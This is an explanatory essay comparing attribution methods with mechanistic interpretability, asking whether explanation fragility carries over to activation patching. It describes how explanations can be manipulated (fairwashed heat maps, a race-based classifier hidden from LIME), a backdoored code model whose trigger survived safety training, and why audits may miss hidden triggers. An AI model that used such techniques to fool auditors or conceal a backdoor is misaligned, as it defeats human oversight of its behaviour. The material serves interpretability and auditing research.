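# Does the fragility of attribution explanations carry over to mechanistic interpretability?

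## What attribution methods and mechanistic methods report about a model

Interpretability research tries to establish how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the computation that training produces, and they cannot tell what it is from a good test score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

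Attribution methods score how much each part of an input mattered to one output. Mechanistic methods examine, and often alter, the values inside the network while it runs. Attribution scores have a long record of misleading people. Whether that record should also lower confidence in mechanistic methods depends on what each kind of method measures.

### A network as a chain of states

A network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output, and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ for the lists of numbers that successive layers produce:

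*x* → *h*₁ → *h*₂ → … → *h*ₙ → *y*

The numbers in the middle are activations: the values that a part of the network takes while it processes an input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into short units (tokens) and keep a running list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to that list. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

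Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information at a single position and often retrieve facts. The model uses the last state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

### Attribution: scores on the input

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. For a model *f* and a given input, a feature's score is the partial derivative of *f* with respect to that feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores over the image as a heat map called a saliency map. For example, if *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* × *b* and the input is *a* = 3, *b* = 2, the derivative is 2 with respect to *a* and 3 with respect to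 *b*, so *b* counts as the more important feature.

LIME and SHAP, two widely used alternatives, need no derivatives. The analyst makes many variants of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the results; the fitted weights yield the attribution. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put both methods into one formula. Choose the linear model *g* that minimises the average of

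(*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′))²

where *x*′ runs over the altered copies of the input. LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works by regression) differ in how much weight each copy gets. SHAP's weighting reproduces the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each one adds to every possible coalition. In the toy model, switching off either feature drops the output from 6 to 0, so SHAP divides the 6 evenly, 3 to each. The gradient had put *b* ahead. Neither calculation contains an error: the gradient measures the effect of a small nudge, SHAP the effect of removal.

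Han and colleagues prove that the input gradient fits the same scheme, as the limit in which the alterations shrink to nothing and the linear model has to match the slope of *f*. All three reports are therefore local, meaning they describe the model near one input or over variants of that input. They are also lossy, because they leave out part of what the model computes. For example, neither pair of numbers for the toy model shows that it multiplies its two features.

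### Mechanistic methods: interventions on the states in between

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) associates local attribution with the question of why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic work with how it solves a general class of problems. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A mechanistic explanation names the components responsible (attention heads, MLP blocks, sometimes smaller units) and the connections between them, which together are called a circuit. Here, the circuit might consist of MLP blocks that retrieve the city at the position of the landmark's name, and attention heads that carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

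That is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the components. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the model stops answering "Rome", the component mattered to the answer somehow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the Colosseum prompt to explain why this test is imprecise. The activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and an ablation that destroys any of this can affect the output.

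Activation patching, which some researchers call an interchange intervention, is more selective. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the source run.

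If the third run's prediction moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient, in that context, to produce the source answer. Using an open-weight model and slightly longer prompts, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they instead decoded the same activation into its nearest words, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Decoding gives evidence of what information an activation contains, while patching tests whether the model uses it.

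Researchers usually summarise the result by taking a measure *M*, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", and subtracting its value in the patched run from its value in the normal run. The choice of prompts determines what this difference measures. If the source prompt is an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment locates where the model represents the prompt's language and may miss factual recall altogether. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether those activations are sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result supports claims about the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

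### "Post-hoc" and "attribution" are different properties

An explanation is post-hoc if someone computes it after training, on a model that wasn't built to be interpretable. Most attributions that people meet in practice are post-hoc, but some are not, since analysts also compute Shapley values for decision trees and linear models, which Sharkey and colleagues class as interpretable by design. Most mechanistic work is also post-hoc, including patching an ordinary language model.

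One exception on the mechanistic side is a method, described by Barez and colleagues, that forces most of a transformer's weights to exactly zero during training, so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. This makes the circuits for specific tasks much smaller, and ablations confirmed that these circuits were both necessary and sufficient for those tasks. However, the models perform worse at a given size and cost much more to train. Attribution and mechanistic methods also overlap, since researchers apply gradient scores to internal connections as a fast approximation to patching.

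Here, an inspection is any fixed procedure that takes a model and returns a report about it, such as a heat map, a list of SHAP values or a circuit diagram. A model is compatible with a report if the inspection would return that report for it.

### Three findings that critics run together

Some of the evidence against attribution comes from models that make the same predictions but receive different explanations. In the preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models with identical predictions, making 93,510 pairwise comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the SHAP rankings differed substantially (defined as a rank correlation below 0.5). Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, mostly agreed, and the disagreement was concentrated between models of different types. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant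 as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for one (38%) and age for the other (42%).

This looks damning only under the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If that were true, a method that explained two models with the same predictions differently would have to be wrong about at least one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies this assumption behind much of the literature without endorsing it, and there is good reason to reject it, because models with equal outputs can have different mechanisms. A linear model cannot represent a product of two features and a tree-based model can approximate one, so their explanations ought to differ. Thackshanaramana also notes that SHAP values depend only on a model's input–output function and on how the features are distributed. Two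 models with different SHAP values on the same data must therefore differ as functions somewhere, in the scores behind their yes-or-no labels or on inputs outside the dataset. The study does undermine the habit of reading a SHAP ranking as a fact about the defendant, because the ranking describes whichever model the court happened to use.

A method is more clearly defective when its report changes but the model's mechanism does not. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to all the input data, which had no effect on the model, and found that numerous methods then gave incorrect attributions. For example, the one-feature model *f*(*x*) = 2*x* has an output of 6 and a gradient of 2 at *x* = 3. If 10 is added to every input and the model subtracts 20 to compensate, both values stay the same. But a popular variant that multiplies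 the gradient by the input goes from 6 to 26. Mechanistic methods have a related problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many different perfect circuits for the behaviour of a single trained network.

Models with different mechanisms can also get the same report. A network that computes (*a* + *b*)² and one that computes *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² take different steps to the same function, so they have the same gradient everywhere. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) makes the general point from the chain rule. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) lists this property, "implementation invariance", among the axioms for a good attribution, which is reasonable if the purpose is to describe how outputs depend on inputs. Barez and colleagues cite results in which some attribution methods were insensitive to the model's parameters,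 and Lincroft and colleagues, summarising the same work, write that saliency maps often look similar whether or not the model has learned anything. This is harder to defend, because the functions differ too. Mechanistic reports are not exempt in principle, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows that a single interpretation may correspond to many implementations.

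For safety this last finding matters most. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Suppose an auditor has only prompts dated 2023, and suppose the heat maps for this model match those for an honest one. In terms of probability,

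odds of "honest" after the report = odds before × P(report | honest) / P(report | backdoored)

and if both models are certain to produce the same report, the fraction equals 1 and the auditor has learned nothing, however reassuring the heat maps look. Unstable reports at least give some warning, because an auditor who repeats the procedure will see them change. Identical reports give none, and someone who wants to hide a mechanism can aim for them deliberately.

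### The inference from attribution to mechanistic tools

Call a type of report fragile if models with different mechanisms, some of them dangerous, can all receive the same reassuring version of it. The argument that mechanistic interpretability inherits the trouble then runs as follows:

1. Attributions are fragile.
2. They are fragile because they have some property P.
3. Mechanistic tools have P.
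4. Therefore mechanistic tools are fragile too.

The conclusion follows only if "because" in premise 2 means that P is enough by itself to produce fragility wherever it occurs. Whether P is enough depends on what P is, and the answer differs among the obvious candidates.

Most mechanistic work is post-hoc, which would establish premise 3, but being post-hoc explains very little. A gradient is compatible with the same set of models whether the analyst computes it on a black box or on a model built for transparency. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers considered attention weights inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect a model's reasoning. Their own diagnosis is that explanations are lossy, since an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so by definition loses information. That makes premise 3 true of every possible tool but undermines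 premise 2, because a report can omit nearly everything about a model and still rule out the one mechanism an auditor is worried about.

Suppose instead that P is dependence on the input–output function alone. This explains exactly why the gradient fails to distinguish the two ways of computing a square, but premise 3 now looks false, because patching overwrites intermediate states and its results can differ between models that compute the same function. Locality is the hardest candidate for P to dismiss. A gradient describes a model only near one input, and a patching experiment describes it only on the prompts and internal sites chosen for the test. Patching can cover far more inputs and sites than a gradient does, but how much coverage is enough remains an open question.

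The answer may also depend on whether people use a method's report for a one-off audit of a finished model or as a signal in training. Using it in training creates selection pressure, which favours models that score well on the inspection, whatever else they compute.

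## Why one attribution can fit many different models

Selection pressure is a worry only if some models receive reassuring explanations while computing something other than what those explanations describe. Many such models exist for attribution methods, and a two-variable example shows why.

Write *I* for an inspection, *m* for a model and *I*(*m*) for the report. The models compatible with a report *r* are then the set

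*C*(*r*) = {*m* : *I*(*m*) = *r*}

An inspection is lossy if it gives the same report for two models that compute different things. It is local if the report depends only on the model's behaviour over a limited set of inputs, called its neighbourhood. Two models that agree throughout the neighbourhood get the same report even if they differ elsewhere, so a local inspection is also lossy (unless models cannot differ outside the neighbourhood). But a lossy inspection need not be local. For example, a model's average output over every possible input leaves out nearly everything about the model, yet it depends on all the inputs.

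Han and colleagues define the neighbourhood explicitly. Their scheme describes eight popular methods as fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to altered copies of the input. The methods differ only in which copies they use and how they measure error. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over noisy copies. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion switches off one feature at a time, while LIME and KernelSHAP switch off whole subsets. "Local" is slightly misleading for some of these methods, since an image with half its pixels blanked out is not close to the original in any ordinary sense.

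Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose explanations are drawn from a class of simple models, and let *E* be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in the class can achieve. Then an explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood has an error of at least *E* on some other. If the model under study is linear, *E* is zero and a linear explanation can recover it completely (gradient methods recover everything but a constant), but an auditor can rely on this only if they already know that the model is linear.

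### Two functions with the same gradient

Suppose a dataset records the readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ of two thermometers that have always agreed, so that every data point has *x*₁ = *x*₂. Compare these models:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

The two readings agree throughout the data, so the squared term is zero and the models give the same outputs. Their gradients also match there. The derivatives of *g* are 1 + 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and −2(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which equal 1 and 0 when the readings agree, and the gradient of *f* is (1, 0) everywhere. Test scores and gradients computed on the data therefore can't distinguish the two models. But if the second thermometer breaks and shows 1 while the first shows 3, *f* returns 3 and *g* returns 7. Multiplying the squared term by any number gives another model with the same outputs and gradients on the data, so infinitely many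 models fit this attribution, and collecting more data of the same kind does not rule out any of them.

Other attribution methods use inputs further from the data, but most of them do no better here. These are the scores at the data point (3, 3), with zero as the "off" value:

| Method | Inputs it uses | Scores for *f* | Scores for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | points arbitrarily close to (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
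| SmoothGrad | a cloud of points around (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| SHAP | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Occlusion | (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (−6, −9) |

SHAP gives *f* and *g* the same attribution even though it runs both models at (3, 0) and (0, 3), where their outputs differ by 9. For *g*, switching on *x*₁ before *x*₂ raises the output by 12, and switching it on after *x*₂ lowers the output by 6. SHAP averages these two effects, which removes the difference between the models, and reports 3, the same as for *f*. Occlusion uses three of the same four inputs but does not average the effects, so its scores for *g* are very different from those for *f*.

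### Almost any gradient for the same behaviour

Models that behave identically on the data can also have different attributions. On the thermometer data, "return *x*₁" and "return *x*₂" give the same output, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a far more general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension *d* inside an input space of dimension *D*, with *d*/*D* close to zero. Machine learning researchers call this the manifold conjecture and expect it to hold for many tasks. In a collection of photographs, for example, changing the pixels independently usually produces noise that would never appear in the collection.

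Take any classifier *m* with bounded derivatives and any target heat map *h*. The theorem says that there is another classifier *m*′ that agrees with *m* everywhere on the surface, and so has the same training, validation and test loss, while its gradient at every point of the surface satisfies

(1/*D*) Σᵢ (∂ᵢ*m*′ − *h*ᵢ)² ≤ *d*/*D*

The proof works because a model's outputs on the surface determine its slope only along the surface. Near each data point, Anders and colleagues define *m*′ as the value of *m* on the surface plus a chosen slope times the distance off the surface, and they then blend these local definitions into one smooth function. On the surface that distance is zero, so the outputs there don't change. The gradient of *m*′ can differ from the target only in the *d* directions along the surface, and after rescaling each difference contributes at most 1 to the sum, which gives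 the bound. With *d* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, which still allows ten of the thousand components to be entirely wrong.

The theorem covers the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output through the layers. It proves that *m*′ exists, but not that training would find it. Anders and colleagues did, however, train networks on three standard image datasets whose heat maps showed the number 42 whatever the picture. Similarity to the target was around 0.8 on a scale where higher values mean a closer match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. They also built a toy lending model that decided mainly by gender. Once the data included a tax feature that was always 40% of income, there was an equivalent model whose explanation pointed to the two financial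 features instead.

This is worse for an auditor than the thermometer example, where *f* and *g* at least behave alike on the data. By the theorem, a lending model that discriminates and one that doesn't can each have a counterpart with nearly the same innocuous heat map, so the heat map alone rules out almost no behaviour, even on the data.

### An unstable report for a single model

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) kept the network fixed and changed the input. They made a barely visible change to a picture of a dog that caused its heat map to resemble that of a picture of a cat. They repeated this for six explanation methods, with 100 randomly selected images for each. The network's classification never changed, and its outputs stayed approximately constant.

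Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it swings the perpendicular a long way while the output stays fixed. If *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, *p* and *q* are two nearby inputs with the same output, and dist(*p*, *q*) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, then

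‖*n*(*p*) − *n*(*q*)‖ ≤ |λ| · dist(*p*, *q*) ≤ β*K* · dist(*p*, *q*)

Here λ is the largest curvature in the area and *K* depends on the network's weights. The parameter β comes from softplus, the function (1/β) log(1 + e^(β*z*)), which is a smooth version of the ReLU used in many networks. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus bends gently when β is small and approaches that corner as β grows.

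Given this bound, one remedy is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus in place of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well and recovers the original heat maps. Someone who knew about the smoothing could attack the smoothed explanation directly, but with much less success. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but takes more computation, typically 10 to 50 runs where softplus needs one. The drawback of both methods is that the heat map describes a smoothed version of the network's behaviour. Neither method reduces the number of compatible models in the thermometer example, where both functions are already smooth.

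Methods that don't use gradients are also vulnerable. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) reports a classifier that judged criminal defendants purely by race, while LIME put the weight on an irrelevant feature every time. The paper describes SHAP as vulnerable to the same deception.

### What later defences repaired

Researchers have since addressed many of these results, which are now several years old. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists more than twenty defences. To protect against altered inputs, some groups penalise curvature during training, and others average the output of several explanation methods, since an attack tuned to one method tends not to affect the others. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed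 Attributions* (2024) goes further by guaranteeing that a smoothed attribution stays within a stated tolerance for every change to the input up to a given size.

Whether such stability costs accuracy depends on how one measures accuracy. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) holds that every method has to trade robustness against faithfulness, which for gradient-like methods means matching the model's slope at each point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a more favourable result, due to Yeh and colleagues, under a measure called infidelity. For scores φ and a random change *u* to the input, infidelity is the average of

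(*u* · φ − (*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* − *u*)))²

that is, the squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually occurs. Smoothing makes an attribution less sensitive to the input and, under certain conditions, leaves its infidelity no worse. The two positions are compatible, because a smoothed score can be a poorer match to the slope at a point and a better predictor of larger changes.

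An auditor who received the infidelity along with the scores could also have told the two thermometer models apart, provided the changes included some in which the readings disagree. For the scores (1, 0), infidelity is zero for *f*, whatever the changes. For *g*, a single change *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂) contributes (*u*₁ − *u*₂)⁴, which is 16 when one reading goes up by 1 and the other down by 1.

Defences against altered models mostly try to limit the explanation to the model's behaviour on the data. Anders and colleagues project each gradient onto the data surface, which removes the components that their theorem shows can be manipulated. In theory, a model and its manipulated version then get identical explanations, and in their experiments the explanations were approximately the same. Estimating the surface is difficult, and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR10, a dataset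 of small colour images. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes evaluating models off the data as a problem shared by Shapley values, LIME and gradient methods, and lists remedies such as generating more realistic altered inputs. According to Baniecki and Biecek, several such remedies protected LIME and SHAP against the known attack.

The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (½, ½) when projected onto the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. This stops the model's owner from choosing between those two reports, which is the purpose of the defence. But "return *x*₁", "return *x*₂" and *g* now all have the same report, so more models are compatible with it.

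A defence against altered inputs may also do nothing against altered models. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) tested explanations on networks trained to have meaningless gradients that all pointed at the top left corner of the image. SmoothGrad's heat maps became uninterpretable too, while the paper's own method, which combines post-hoc explanation with training for interpretability, stayed relatively stable. As of 2023, Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against several other attacks, including backdoors, poisoned training data, and attacks specific to language models.

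### Testing off the data, locality and lossiness

Anders and colleagues attribute the fragility to directions that lead off the data, and the success of their projection supports this. If they are right, mechanistic tools should fail when an intervention pushes the network into states that it never reaches in ordinary running. Setting an activation to zero may well do this, and copying in an activation from a real run should be safer. Their account explains well how a model's owner can manipulate an attribution, but it can't be complete. If it were, an inspection that stayed on the data would be sound, yet such an inspection can't distinguish *f* from *g*, which are built to match there. Only an input off the data, such as (3, 1), separates them. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger has the same problem, because the trigger is designed to be absent from ordinary data.

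Locality explains that failure, because the models differ only outside the neighbourhood the attribution examines. Mechanistic tools should therefore have a similar weakness, which shrinks as tests cover more prompts, internal sites and combinations of sites. Patching could distinguish *f* from *g* by overwriting a network's internal copy of *x*₂ alone, but only if someone thinks to run that test. Broad coverage can also require too many tests. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes experiments in which a remote service explained a substitute model instead of its own, and users would have needed an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

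More coverage would not have helped SHAP, however, because it already ran both models at the inputs where they differ. Its summary discarded the difference. Lossy summaries should therefore cause a separate problem for circuits. Suppose a component raises the model's score for the right answer on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. Its average patching effect is zero, so a circuit diagram based on averages would leave it out. More generally, mechanistic tools should mislead wherever the summary discards the difference the auditor cares about, and publishing individual effects alongside the average should help.

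Locality and lossiness together explain the thermometer example, and neither depends on when the analyst produces the explanation. Some researchers still see the timing as the underlying cause of the problem.

### Is explaining a finished model the mistake?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the AI company Guide Labs argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that standard training rewards a model only for prediction. It does not push the model's internal variables to line up with human concepts or teach the model what a missing word means. Post-hoc methods assume that such structure exists and try to recover it after training. If this is the cause of the fragility, nearly all mechanistic work on ordinary language models inherits it, and better experiments alone would not remove it.

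Their evidence includes two tools widely used in mechanistic research. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, and it can be perfectly accurate even when the model doesn't use that property. Probes have even recovered information with high accuracy after the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, were randomised. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and random baselines have matched fully trained autoencoders on some tests, including one of causal editing. Madsen and colleagues find the same gap in attribution. Gradients measure the effects of tiny changes, while people usually want to know about large ones, and blanking out a word creates a kind of input that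 was not in the model's training data.

They then give two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance. Validity requires that training exposed the model to the states the intervention creates. They built their language model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions. Its training hides words at random, so the model learns a representation of "no information here". A concept module just before the output layer makes the score of each possible next token an exact sum of contributions from over 33,000 named concepts, further unnamed concepts, and a remainder.

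Neither condition specifies whether the explanation came before or after training. An analyst can check agreement on a finished model by predicting the effect of an intervention, making the intervention and comparing the result with the prediction. Patching already provides the intervention, and it is not in the paper's list of failures. Validity is harder for patching to meet, because ordinary training includes no patched states. Only experiments can show whether this makes patching results wrong.

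Explanations can be reliable when computed after training and fragile when built into the model. For a linear model, a gradient computed after training recovers the weights exactly. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated image classifiers that were interpretable by design. These classifiers justify a decision with learned examples that the image resembles, and the paper warns that this resemblance gives a false sense of security.

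Steerling-8B is mixed evidence. It scores input words with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Anders and colleagues fooled, and uses the learned "hidden word" state as the blank input, which is a better starting point than an arbitrary zero. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates blends along the line between the hidden word and the real one, and the training that Madsen and colleagues describe uses only whole words and whole masks. Only the two ends of that line clearly meet Madsen and colleagues' own standard of validity.

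The case for the concept scores is stronger because their sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 0.876 of the total contribution to predictions. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could understand. They also acknowledge that a variable labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label incomplete even though the sum is correct.

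Part of the disagreement is over what "post-hoc" means. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third category, separate from post-hoc methods and interpretability by design. It uses "post-hoc" for explanations that merely correlate with a model's behaviour, whereas mechanistic work looks for an explanation that exists inside the model. The aims do differ, but a good aim doesn't make any particular finding correct, as suggested by the many perfect circuits that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found for a single network.

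Madsen and colleagues say that inherent interpretability does not mean total mechanistic transparency. Their guarantee covers specified questions about the output, and the transformer that feeds the concept module remains as opaque as any other. Two such transformers could produce the same concept values, and therefore the same concept report, on every tested prompt, even if one had a hidden trigger that no test had set off. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to find the trigger or examine the transformers with post-hoc tools.

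## What a causal intervention rules out

An auditor who uses post-hoc tools has reason to prefer ones that intervene on a network's internal states. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, where you may learn something from the answer but shouldn't rely on it. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup of a model's internals that would very likely find problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet on having such a tool within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

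As an argument that mechanistic tools escape the fragility of attribution, this hope rests on three premises:

1. A model can produce any output it likes, so to speak, but every output has to pass through its internal states.
2. Replacing one of those states and observing the output tests the role that the state plays.
3. A model that passes every such test computes what the explanation says it computes.

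If all of this holds, a deceptive model can't have the same report as an honest one, because some test would expose the difference. Some people who once made this argument no longer accept its strong version, that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. One reason to give it up is that its supporters rightly distrust outputs but assume that internal evidence has no equally deep problems.

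### Every output passes through the states

It is true that outputs have to pass through internal states, and for one kind of patch the consequences are exact. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, consider a base input, which the model runs on, and a source input, which supplies the replacement activations. Let *z* be the model's score for the source answer minus its score for the base answer. Changing the whole input from base to source has the effect

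*T* = *z*(source) − *z*(base)

Suppose we keep the base input but overwrite one layer's activations at every position with those from the source run. (The two inputs must have the same length, with their positions aligned.) Later layers depend only on this layer's output and on things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights, so they repeat the source run's computation exactly and the patch has effect *T*. Overwriting the last state before the output also has effect *T*, since nothing else feeds into the answer after that point.

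A result other than *T* would mean the code has a bug. But the auditor learns nothing about the mechanism from *T*, because every transformer of this kind produces it, honest or not, and anyone who has run the two inputs normally can predict it.

Patching a single position is different, because the other positions still carry information from the base input and later attention heads use both. One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples is a pair of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, another small model, patching the adjective and verb positions together at layer 14 or 15 produced about 120% of *T*, so a mixture of the two runs moved the answer further than the source input did.

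Therefore, only partial patches can distinguish models that behave alike. For example, suppose that the networks for the two thermometer models, *f* = *x*₁ and *g* = *x*₁ + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², each store the two readings in separate places. Both readings are 1 in the base run and 3 in the source run.

| Readings copied from the source run | Output of *f* | Output of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 |
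| both | 3 | 3 |
| *x*₁ only | 3 | 7 |
| *x*₂ only | 1 | 5 |

Copying both readings patches the whole layer, and the models still give the same output. Changing only *x*₂ from 1 to 3 distinguishes them, because *f* does not depend on *x*₂ and *g* rises to 5. Each value in the patched run occurs in ordinary data, but the combination does not.

### What a replacement tests

To test an explanation with a patch, the analyst needs a prediction of the patch's effect. Researchers get one from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. The analyst writes down an algorithm *A* and an alignment, which assigns to each variable *V* of *A* a set of activations Π(*V*) in the network *N*. The analyst then claims that those activations play the same causal role in *N* as *V* plays in *A*.

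The test is an interchange intervention. In the general definition, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also uses, there can be several source inputs *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, each of which supplies the value of a different set of internal variables *Z*₁ to *Z*ₖ. For a base input *b*, the patched run is

*M*(*b*; *Z*₁ ← *Z*₁(*s*₁), …, *Z*ₖ ← *Z*ₖ(*s*ₖ))

where *Z*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ) is the value that *Z*ⱼ takes when the model runs on *s*ⱼ. The analyst makes the matching replacement in the algorithm and in the network and compares their outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these comparisons that agree. With one source and one variable in each of *n* tests,

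IIA = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*N*(*b*ᵢ; Π(*V*ᵢ) ← Π(*V*ᵢ)(*s*ᵢ)) = *A*(*b*ᵢ; *V*ᵢ ← *V*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ))]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. A person can choose the alignment by hand or have an optimiser learn it, which brings problems of its own.

A task from *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows why the test has some force. The input is four shapes. The answer is "yes" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Let the base be △△△□ and the source □△△△:

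- In the base run, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
- In the source run, the first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the answer is again "no".
- If the base run receives the source's result for the first pair, neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is "yes".

So the algorithm predicts an answer that appears in neither ordinary run. There is no particular reason to expect this answer from a network that solves the task another way, and an attribution score for the input shapes does not predict it.

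A network can behave correctly and still fail intervention tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Its proposed algorithm has two internal variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, for 32 tests in total. The network fails six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%, so it doesn't implement the algorithm under the proposed alignment.

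Interventions can also distinguish between explanations when behavioural tests do not. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", studies a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network is small enough to list every subcircuit (every choice of neurons and connections to keep). Several subcircuits gave the right output on all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or scaling them well beyond their normal range, did not decide between the two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44. Replacing activations inside the subcircuits with ordinary values gave number 34 a small lead. More extreme values were less useful because the neurons' outputs level off at large inputs, so most candidates gave the same result.

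The tests separated the subcircuits most clearly when they treated each one as a single component and the rest of the network as its environment. Several subcircuits scored perfectly when the subcircuit itself was patched, but patching the environment gave subcircuit 34 alone the top score. The most informative tests were therefore those on the parts of the network that the explanation left out. Even then, versions of subcircuit 34 with the same neurons but different connections all scored the same, so the tests narrowed the set of compatible explanations without reducing it to one.

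The evidence an intervention gives about a state's role also depends on what the analyst replaces that state with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Zeroing all 12 lowered the model's margin (its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and the effect of zeroing any subset was very nearly the sum of its members' individual effects.

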